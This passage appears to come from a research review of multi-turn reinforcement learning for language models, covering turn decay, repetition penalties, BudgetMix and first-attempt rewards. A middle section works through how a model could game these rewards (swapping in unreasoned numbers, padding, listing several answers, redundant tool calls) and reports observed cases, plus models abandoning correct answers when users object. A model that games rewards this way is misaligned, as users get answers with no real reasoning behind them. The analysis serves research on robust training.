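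Liu, Song and colleagues were surprised to find that updating the model on every response worked better than updating it on the last one alone, even though the earlier responses in a successful episode are all wrong. In DRIFT, training on the last response alone worked better. The results probably differ because, under GRPO, failed episodes offset the reinforcement of wrong answers in successful ones. DRIFT's weights are never negative, so nothing offsets that reinforcement.

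### Feedback that explains the error

Liu, Song and colleagues argue that multi-turn training is unnecessary when earlier attempts give the model little information about the final one. Feedback such as "try again" only rules out an answer. If the feedback also explains what went wrong, multi-turn training can help more, even when the model gets only a single attempt.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback only on problems where every rollout fails. A person or a model describes the main error and suggests steps to fix it. The model being trained then generates a new group of rollouts using this feedback. If only some of them succeed, GRPO trains the model on the contrast within the group. If all of them succeed, a second training objective compares them with the previous, failed group. If all of them still fail when the turns run out, the model is not updated on that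 problem.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested it on single attempts without feedback. It averaged 46.3% over eight tests, compared with 39.6% for ordinary GRPO and 30.2% before training. The gain doesn't come from the additional turns alone, because the method also makes extra attempts at the hardest problems and uses advice that ordinary GRPO doesn't include. No study of a bare "try again", which gives neither advice nor a diagnosis, has found a first-attempt gain this large.

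### Better recovery, but no better single steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined where the gains from multi-turn reinforcement learning come from. They compared models before and after this training, so their study doesn't show how multi-turn training compares with single-turn training. The main experiments use four tasks: finding a path across a grid (FrozenLake), submitting a program and revising it after seeing which tests failed (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL), and querying a database (InterCode-SQL).

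With the full turn budget, the trained models did better than the untrained ones, even when both had up to 128 attempts per task. Zhu and colleagues then reduced the number of turns. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts, before and after training with GRPO.

| Task | Quarter budget, before | Quarter budget, after | Full budget, before | Full budget, after |
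|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Training helped on every task with the full budget but on none with a quarter of it. The largest reversal was for an 8B model on DeepCoder-MT, where success on the quarter budget fell from 42.8% to 31.5%. A short budget makes some FrozenLake and BFCL problems impossible to solve, but that can't explain the result on DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, where a single submission can in principle solve any problem.

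To compare single steps, Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained models in the same situations, half from each model's episodes, and sampled 16 next actions from each model. They scored each action by its exact value on FrozenLake and by the share of tests the program passed on DeepCoder-MT. The trained model's actions were better on average in 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. Its average action quality was no higher either, which matters because ties could put both models below 50%. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10.

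The result was different after an error. On FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues inserted a random move that led away from the goal, and on DeepCoder-MT they had a small model damage the program. The trained model then chose the better next action in 65.7% of cases on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. It was also more likely to go on to solve the task:

| Success after an inserted error | Before training | After training |
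|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 22.9% | 38.5% |

Models may recover more easily from an inserted error than from one of their own, since they tend to copy their earlier wrong answers. A smaller test on BFCL used 191 tool-call errors that the trained and untrained models had made themselves, about half from each. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, and the untrained model corrected 27.2%.

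These results fit the evidence on retries. When a model retries a mathematics problem, every turn after the first follows an error. If multi-turn training mainly improves recovery from errors, it should not help on the first turn and should help more as the number of turns grows. Liu and colleagues' appendix shows this pattern.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model better at combining ordinary steps into a solution. On command-line tasks, the probabilities that the untrained model assigned to the trained model's individual actions overlapped heavily with those it assigned to its own. But the trained model assigned far higher probabilities to its own whole successful episodes than the untrained model did. This second result is weak evidence for their explanation, because episodes sampled from any model are, on average, at least as probable under that model as under another.

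### Varying the turn budget

The loss at short budgets may come from training with only one budget. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the step limit for training episodes. In a text game that takes at least four steps, a 1.5B model trained with a limit of six improved from 5% to 55%, so training can work well even when the limit is only two steps above the minimum.

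Training over several turns needs some successes to learn from. On software repair tasks, an 8B model allowed ten tool calls still scored 3% after training. With 40 calls, training raised its score from 4% to 22%, but Wang and Ammanabrolu also doubled the length of text it could use, which may account for some of the gain.

BudgetMix, Zhu and colleagues' method, trains one model on many turn budgets. For each task, the program picks a budget at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt includes the budget and the number of turns remaining. Rollouts in a group share a budget, and a rollout that runs out of turns gets zero reward. The reward is otherwise unchanged.

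The table shows the average success of Qwen3-4B over the four tasks, again with eight attempts per task.

| Share of full budget at test time | Before training | GRPO with full budget | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.6% | 20.9% | 28.3% |
| 50% | 34.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 75% | 39.8% | 47.1% | 51.5% |
| 100% | 42.5% | 51.9% | 53.3% |

Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat full-budget training by an average of 7.5 points at 25% of the budget, 5.3 at 50% and 4.0 at 75%. With the full budget, its average lead was about one point, and it did worse in only two of 24 comparisons, by 0.3 points or less. It also stopped the quality of single steps from declining.

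BudgetMix is closely related to turn decay. Suppose the full budget is five turns, the program picks each budget from one to five equally often, and the model behaves the same whatever the budget. A model that needs n turns gets a reward of 1 if the budget is at least n and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 for n from one to five. This is the linear schedule that Liu and colleagues tested.

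The two methods still train a model differently. In the earlier group of four successful rollouts, three succeeded on the first turn and one on the second. Turn decay gave the slower rollout an advantage of −1.73, which applied to both its wrong first answer and its correct second one. Under BudgetMix with a budget of one turn, that rollout ends after its wrong answer, so the −1.73 applies only to that answer. With a budget of two or more, all four rollouts earn 1, so there is no update. BudgetMix therefore never gives a correct answer a negative advantage when the reward is either 1 or 0.

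A model that knows its budget can give its best immediate answer when it has one turn and take a slower, more reliable approach when it has five. Under turn decay, the same reward covers both cases, and a steep schedule can favour the quick approach even when the model has many turns. Chung and colleagues varied the number of attempts for the same reason.

Turn decay is still the more direct way to save turns. Under BudgetMix, a model with a budget of five turns gets the same reward for succeeding on the fifth as on the first, so the reward doesn't encourage it to finish early. BudgetMix also depends on knowing the budget, and users who type "try again" rarely say how many more attempts they will allow.

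Zhu and colleagues didn't compare BudgetMix with turn decay. The most similar method to turn decay that they tested was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state and discounts later rewards by 5% per step. At a quarter of the budget, the 4B model scored 38.4% on FrozenLake with GiGPO and 28.7% with GRPO. GiGPO made no difference on DeepCoder-MT, where the same state rarely recurs. PPO did equally well on FrozenLake, so the benefit may come from judging individual steps more accurately rather than from the discount. Adding BudgetMix to GiGPO raised the scores to 46.3% on FrozenLake and 36.5% on DeepCoder-MT.

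### Tying the reward to the first attempt

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, wanted the benefits of multi-turn training without weaker first attempts. Their models write GPU kernels, with up to three turns per training episode and detailed error messages in between. If the reward depended only on the best kernel in an episode, a model could afford a careless first attempt. They instead use

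R = 0.75 · s₁ + 0.25 · max(s₁, s₂, s₃) + bonus

where s₁ to s₃ are the scores of the successive kernels. A success on the first turn earns a bonus, a success on the second earns a smaller one or none, and a success on the third never earns one. A kernel that fails completely scores −1, and a correct one scores at least 1, with more for speed. Leaving out speed, the rewards are as follows.

| Episode | First score | Best score | Reward before bonus |
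|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on turn 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct on turn 2 or 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Never correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The update uses only the first response. The later turns matter because they show which failed first attempts were close to working. If four rollouts all fail on the first turn and one succeeds on the third, the successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, so training makes its first attempt more likely. If only the first turn were scored, all four would score the same and GRPO would provide no learning signal.

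Cheng and colleagues tested versions of their 27B model that were each trained without one part of the training. They measured accuracy as the average over eight single attempts at each task.

| Version | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved in at least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 79.4% | 84.8% |
| Full method | 88.6% | 93.2% |
| Without the first-attempt reward | 83.5% | 88.4% |
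| Without single-turn training first | 84.3% | 90.8% |

Tying the reward to the first attempt added about five points. Single-turn training before the multi-turn stage added about four, which suggests that the two kinds of training work well in sequence. Cheng and colleagues think that without it, a model wastes its early feedback on basic formatting and compilation errors. The table doesn't include a model trained only on single turns, so we can't tell from it how much the multi-turn stage adds.

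This reward suits a model that will mostly get one attempt. Baronio and colleagues' multi-turn kernel model, which had no such anchor, lost its lead when tested on single attempts. But if the update leaves out later responses, the model gets no direct practice at repairing its own work. Cheng and colleagues add that practice separately. Late in training, they take problems on which every rollout failed and put one failed kernel and its error message into a new prompt. They mix a small share of these prompts into the ordinary tasks and update the model on the whole repair. Without the repair prompts, accuracy on a single attempt fell to 83.2%, so practice at repair also seems to help the model write a correct kernel the first time.

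## How can a model exploit these rewards?

In theory, a model can exploit both turn decay and a repetition penalty. No study seems to report a model learning to do so, but researchers have seen similar exploits with related rewards, such as bonuses for varied reasoning or well-aimed tool calls.

### New answers without new reasoning

A model can avoid a repetition penalty that compares text by rewording an old answer. Liu and colleagues print no example of their trained model doing this, but one of their episodes suggests that it might work. In the matrix problem, the model's first answer was a sentence objecting that the question was inconsistent. The episode still earned 0.25, the same as the other printed episode that succeeded on turn three. Either the program counted the objection as an effective answer or the printed figure leaves out the penalty. If sentences count, a model could write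 a different one on every turn and avoid the penalty.

Comparing answers by value would catch rewording but not arbitrary guesses. Five serious attempts earn the same as the answers 53, 54, 55, 56 and 57 if all of them are wrong. A serious attempt can even earn less than a guess. Suppose λ is 0.1, the reward halves each turn, and a model has already given four different wrong answers. If it works through the problem again, it has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer and a 50% chance of reaching an old one. A success earns 0.031 and a repeat costs 0.02, so the attempt earns on average

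0.2 × 0.031 − 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.004

while a number picked at random earns about zero.

The model earns the most, 0.006 on average, by working through the problem again and writing a different number whenever it reaches an old answer. This does no harm in training, where the old answer is certainly wrong, but it gives a user a number with no reasoning behind it. Linear decay makes a serious attempt earn more than a random guess (0.03 against zero), but swapping the number still earns the most (0.04). This behaviour would not be new, because the untrained model already gave different answers after identical working in the alphabet puzzle.

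### Rewarding variety among wrong responses

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a model exploiting a reward for variety. Its method, DIVER, adds a bonus to GRPO in single-turn training. DIVER samples eight responses to each question and compares each one with the other seven. One version of the bonus measures how little a response's wording overlaps with that of the others, and another measures the share of its formulas that appear in none of them.

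Hu, Zhang and colleagues tried giving the variety bonus to correct responses only, to wrong responses only, and to all responses. When wrong responses could earn it, outputs became much longer and test performance dropped severely. Adding a length penalty limited the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Only the version that restricted the bonus to correct responses worked. Using both measures of variety, it averaged 43.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for GRPO without the bonus. This version also capped the bonus and reduced its weight during training.

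A model can raise its score on the formula measure by padding its response. A response scores 0.25 if one of its four formulas appears in no other response. Adding 12 irrelevant formulas that are also unique raises the score to 13/16, or 0.81. On a hard problem, this is much easier than finding the answer. A length penalty discourages padding, but a wrong response can still earn the bonus by being unusual, which may be why accuracy did not recover.

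The bonus adds up to a plain reward for variety, because the final potential is the diversity score of the finished response. It therefore matters a great deal which responses can earn it. The paper presents the bonus as potential-based, which would mean that it cannot change which policy is best, but that guarantee requires the final potential to be zero.

A repetition penalty within an episode can't use the same remedy. An episode contains at most one correct answer, so the penalty has to compare wrong ones. Applying it only to successful episodes would remove it from problems where every rollout fails, which is where it is most useful. Applying it only to failed episodes keeps late successes ranked above failures, but resembles the version of DIVER that rewarded variety among errors.

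The growth in length probably doesn't carry over, because each turn adds at most one effective answer however long the response is. The loss of accuracy might carry over, because when every rollout in a group fails, GRPO turns even a small difference in variety into a full-sized advantage. On the hardest problems, the model would then learn only to vary its answers. However, a new answer is useful after a rejection in a way that an unusual first response is not.

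The two studies that penalised repetition within an episode report no collapse. Success rates held up in Liu and colleagues' study, and Dupty and colleagues' household agent completed more tasks with the penalty than without it. Both studies used PPO, so they don't rule out a collapse under GRPO.

*DPEPO* (2026) also reports stable behaviour. It trains agents to explore several copies of an environment in parallel and gives them a bonus for variety at each step. It attributes the stability partly to the limit on how much text the model can process at once, since exceeding that limit counts as failure. Redundant actions also earn less of the bonus. A firm limit on length may therefore be safer than a penalty that the model can offset by earning a bonus.

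### Several answers in one turn

Under turn decay, a model gains by putting several answers into one turn. In the earlier example, the three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and trying them one at a time earns 0.35 on average under exponential decay. Submitting all three at once would earn 0.5 every time if the checker accepted the list. Both strategies earn 1 under a constant reward, so the decay alone creates the incentive in this example.

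Some checkers would accept a list of answers. In pilot runs for *Room to Reconsider*, a study of how models respond to objections, Lee (2026) found that extracting an answer from free text often picked up options the model had only mentioned. Liu and colleagues' trained model submitted two lists in the divisor problem, though apparently not to improve its odds. Neither list contained the correct answer, so we can't tell whether their checker would have accepted one that did.

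*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports this exploit in a model trained to name emotions without a fixed set of labels. The model began to list many emotion words, because each extra word raised the chance of matching the reference and synonyms did not lower the score. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the number of words in the model's list and in the reference. For a mathematics problem with a single answer, the program can reject any submission that contains more than one.

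### Skipping checks and giving up

In training, a model can also rely on "try again" to find its mistakes instead of checking its own answers. Suppose its first guess is right 60% of the time, and checking would catch and fix every mistake. With two turns and a constant reward, the model earns 1 whether it checks the guess itself or leaves that to the program. The table shows its reward under exponential decay.

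| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Check within the first turn, then answer | 0.50 |
| Guess, then fix the answer if told "try again" | 0.40 |
| Spend the first turn checking and answer on the second | 0.25 |

Turn decay therefore encourages checking within a turn and discourages checking that needs a separate turn, such as running a program. Liu and colleagues' limit of 100 words per response leaves little room for checking within a turn. The effect of turn decay on checking follows from the formula, but it also fits the smaller loss on single attempts that Liu, Song and colleagues found with turn decay. The habit matters outside training because a user who doesn't know the answer can't check the model's.

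Turn decay alone doesn't reward giving up early, but it makes a success on turn five worth so little that almost any penalty outweighs it. In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, a model that could end the episode after four different wrong answers would earn more by stopping than by making a serious fifth attempt and submitting whatever answer it found.

No study seems to have observed this under turn decay, but length limits produce a related bias. In *DLER* (2025), responses that exceeded a target length earned no reward. Early in training, all 16 rollouts earned zero on about half of the questions, mostly because they were too long. Those questions provided no training signal, so training favoured easier ones that the model could already solve within the limit. The model quickly shortened its responses, then later lengthened them again to use the available space. Without a step to filter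 out such questions, its responses tended to settle at a shorter length.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) therefore uses a weaker penalty on difficult problems, so the model can reason for longer. A response that reaches the maximum length without finishing still gets the full penalty, which discourages the model from wasting the whole budget. Turn decay could likewise be milder on problems that most rollouts fail.

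### Rewarding tool calls for their aim

More detailed rewards give a model more to exploit. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by cropping them, searching for similar images and searching for text. For each training question, a stronger model lists the N pieces of evidence needed. During training, a judge model checks whether each call aims at one of them and whether the model then extracts the information from the result. The process reward is

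(0.7 · I + 0.3 · G − 0.3 · M − 0.1 · D) / N

where I is the number of needed pieces the model extracted, G the number it aimed at, M the number of calls that aimed at nothing needed, and D the number of repeated calls for the same piece. The program adds half of this to the rewards for a correct answer and a valid format.

In one run, Long and colleagues left out the reward for extracted information and the penalty for repeats, so the process reward depended only on where the model aimed its calls. The process reward rose to about 1.6, while the reward for correct answers collapsed after about step 100.

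| | Full reward | Aim only | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on search questions | 59.4% | 34.6% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy on visual questions | 83.4% | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| Tool calls per question | 1.55 | 5.36 | 3.11 |

In one published example, the aim-only model found a game's release date with its first search, then ran eight more searches for the same date. Under OTC-PO, the opposite happened and tool calls collapsed to zero.

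The published formula can't produce a reward of 1.6 because it counts each piece of evidence only once. Even without the weights, the aim-only reward could not exceed 1. That run must have used a different calculation, presumably one that rewarded every well-aimed call, which would explain the repeated searches.

Another run removed only the penalty for repeats and kept the reward for extracted information. It did not collapse, so that reward seems to have been the main safeguard. Adding the penalty reduced redundant calls from 13.5% to 1.0% of all calls. The full reward mainly reduced the number of calls. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with a reward for correct answers only (69.7% against 69.6%), although the model in that comparison trained on about half as many examples.

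The penalty for repeats could also make a model give up too soon. If a well-aimed call fails, a second attempt with probability p of success adds 0.7p on average to the bracket in the formula and incurs a penalty of 0.1, so it raises the process reward only if p is above 1/7, or about 14%. The true threshold is lower when the missing evidence would also help the model answer correctly, because trying again then also raises the expected reward for a correct answer.

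### Dropping a correct answer when a user objects

Training on "try again" may also teach a model to abandon correct answers when users object. In Liu and colleagues' setup, the message only follows wrong answers, so repeating the previous answer never succeeds, and the repetition penalty discourages it further. The best policy in training is therefore to always change the answer after "try again". Outside training, users sometimes object to correct answers, and a model that had learned this policy would replace them with wrong ones.

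No study seems to have tested whether training on "try again" makes models drop correct answers more often. Many models drop correct answers even without such training. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, in two separate tests.

| Model | Correct at first | Dropped after "Are you sure?" | Dropped after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed in each test |
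|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 | 6 and 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 | 10 and 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 | 7 and 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 | 12 and 18 |

Newer models have replaced most of these, but the results show how much the wording of an objection can matter. GPT-5.2 dropped over half of its correct answers when asked if it was sure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 71% of its correct answers when told it was wrong. It is therefore hard to predict how a habit learned from "try again" would carry over to other objections.

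*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a message closer to "try again". Over nine further turns of prompts to "think again", GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 30.3% to a low of 24.6%. With "You are wrong", it fell from 31.5% to 19.1%.

Training that includes no objections can also make a model more sensitive to them. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions. The model learned first from a larger model's reasoning, then from its own correct answers, and finally from pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers. After each stage, they told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this lowered accuracy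 by 3.7 points after the first stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after the third. The loss also grew as a share of the model's accuracy, from 13% to 22%, so it didn't grow only because the model had more correct answers to lose.

### When objections help

Objections can also improve accuracy, depending on the length of the model's reply. Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and objected to each answer without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens in reply, it dropped 8.4% of its correct answers and fixed 12.3% of its wrong ones, and accuracy barely changed. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it dropped 13.6% and fixed 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

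If a model drops a share k of its correct answers and fixes a share c of its wrong ones, objections raise accuracy when the share of challenged answers that were correct is below

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is 76%. It would be 30% if the model fixed as many wrong answers but changed every correct one. A model that always changes its answer could therefore still help someone who objects mainly to wrong answers, but not someone who routinely asks "Are you sure?".

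The type of question may matter too. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that objections without a reason made models drop correct answers to factual questions but did not help them fix wrong ones. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 mini and o4-mini gained more on mathematics tasks from being told "incorrect" every time than from being told "correct" every time. A model can redo a calculation, but it may be unable to check a fact it remembers wrongly.

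Lee also tried to stop Qwen3-4B from dropping correct answers by changing its internal activations. When replies contained no reasoning, this cut the share of correct answers it dropped from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it fixed from 13.8% to 1.5%. With short replies, a single tendency to change answers seems to drive both behaviours. Lee found no sign of this link when replies were long. Liu and colleagues' limit of 100 words is close to Lee's short setting, so their training could be strengthening that general tendency instead of teaching the model to recognise its mistakes. Nobody has run Lee's test on their models, so this is only a prediction.

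### Challenging correct answers in training

An obvious remedy is to include episodes in which the challenge is mistaken. The program would sometimes send "try again" after a correct answer and reward the model for keeping it. Suppose a model gives its first answer an 80% chance of being right and its second choice a 10% chance. The program challenges every wrong answer and a share m of the correct ones. After a challenge, the model should keep its answer if

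0.8 · m > 0.1

that is, if the program challenges more than one in eight correct answers.

| Share of correct answers challenged | Chance the first answer is right after a challenge | Chance the second choice is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | Change |
| 10% | 29% | 36% | Change |
| 50% | 67% | 17% | Keep |

As the last row shows, the model now keeps its answer on all problems like this one, including the 20% where the challenge was justified, so training brings back some of the repetition it was meant to remove. A less certain model, with chances of 40% and 30%, would still change its answer when the program challenged half of the correct answers. The right share of correct answers to challenge depends on how often real users object to them, which developers would have to estimate.

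The remedy also depends on how well a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Lee applied the change to Qwen3-4B's activations only when an estimate suggested that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the true answers to decide. When Lee told the model to revise an answer only if it had grounds to, its behaviour barely changed.

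Turn decay and the repetition penalty would also need adjusting. Under exponential decay, a model that keeps its correct answer after one mistaken challenge would receive 0.25 − λ/2 instead of 0.5. To avoid this, the program could stop counting turns and repeats at the first correct answer, and give that reward only if the model keeps the answer.

Kumar and colleagues measured a similar trade-off before they developed SCoRe. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate examples of revision, then asked it to revise every answer to a set of mathematics problems. In the prompt, they told it only that there might be an error. The percentages in the table are shares of all problems.

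| Training examples | Right changed to wrong | Wrong changed to right | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 4.6% | −11.2 |
| The model's own successful revisions | 19.6% | 5.4% | −14.2 |
| The same, plus correct answers kept | 2.2% | 2.6% | +0.4 |
| Wrong responses paired with correct ones | 3.6% | 5.4% | +1.8 |
| The same, plus correct answers kept | 0% | 0% | 0 |

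In the second and fourth rows, every first answer in the training examples was wrong, as it is in training on "try again". The model then dropped more correct answers than before in one case and far fewer in the other, so training only on wrong first answers doesn't always make a model drop correct ones. Adding examples in which a correct answer is kept reduced the number of dropped answers in both cases, but the model also fixed half as many mistakes in one and stopped changing its answers altogether in the other.

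Reinforcement learning might balance keeping correct answers and fixing wrong ones better than imitation does, because it can reward both, as SCoRe does. Using this approach to train on "try again" would take extra computation, since each mistaken "try again" adds a turn to a problem the model has already solved.
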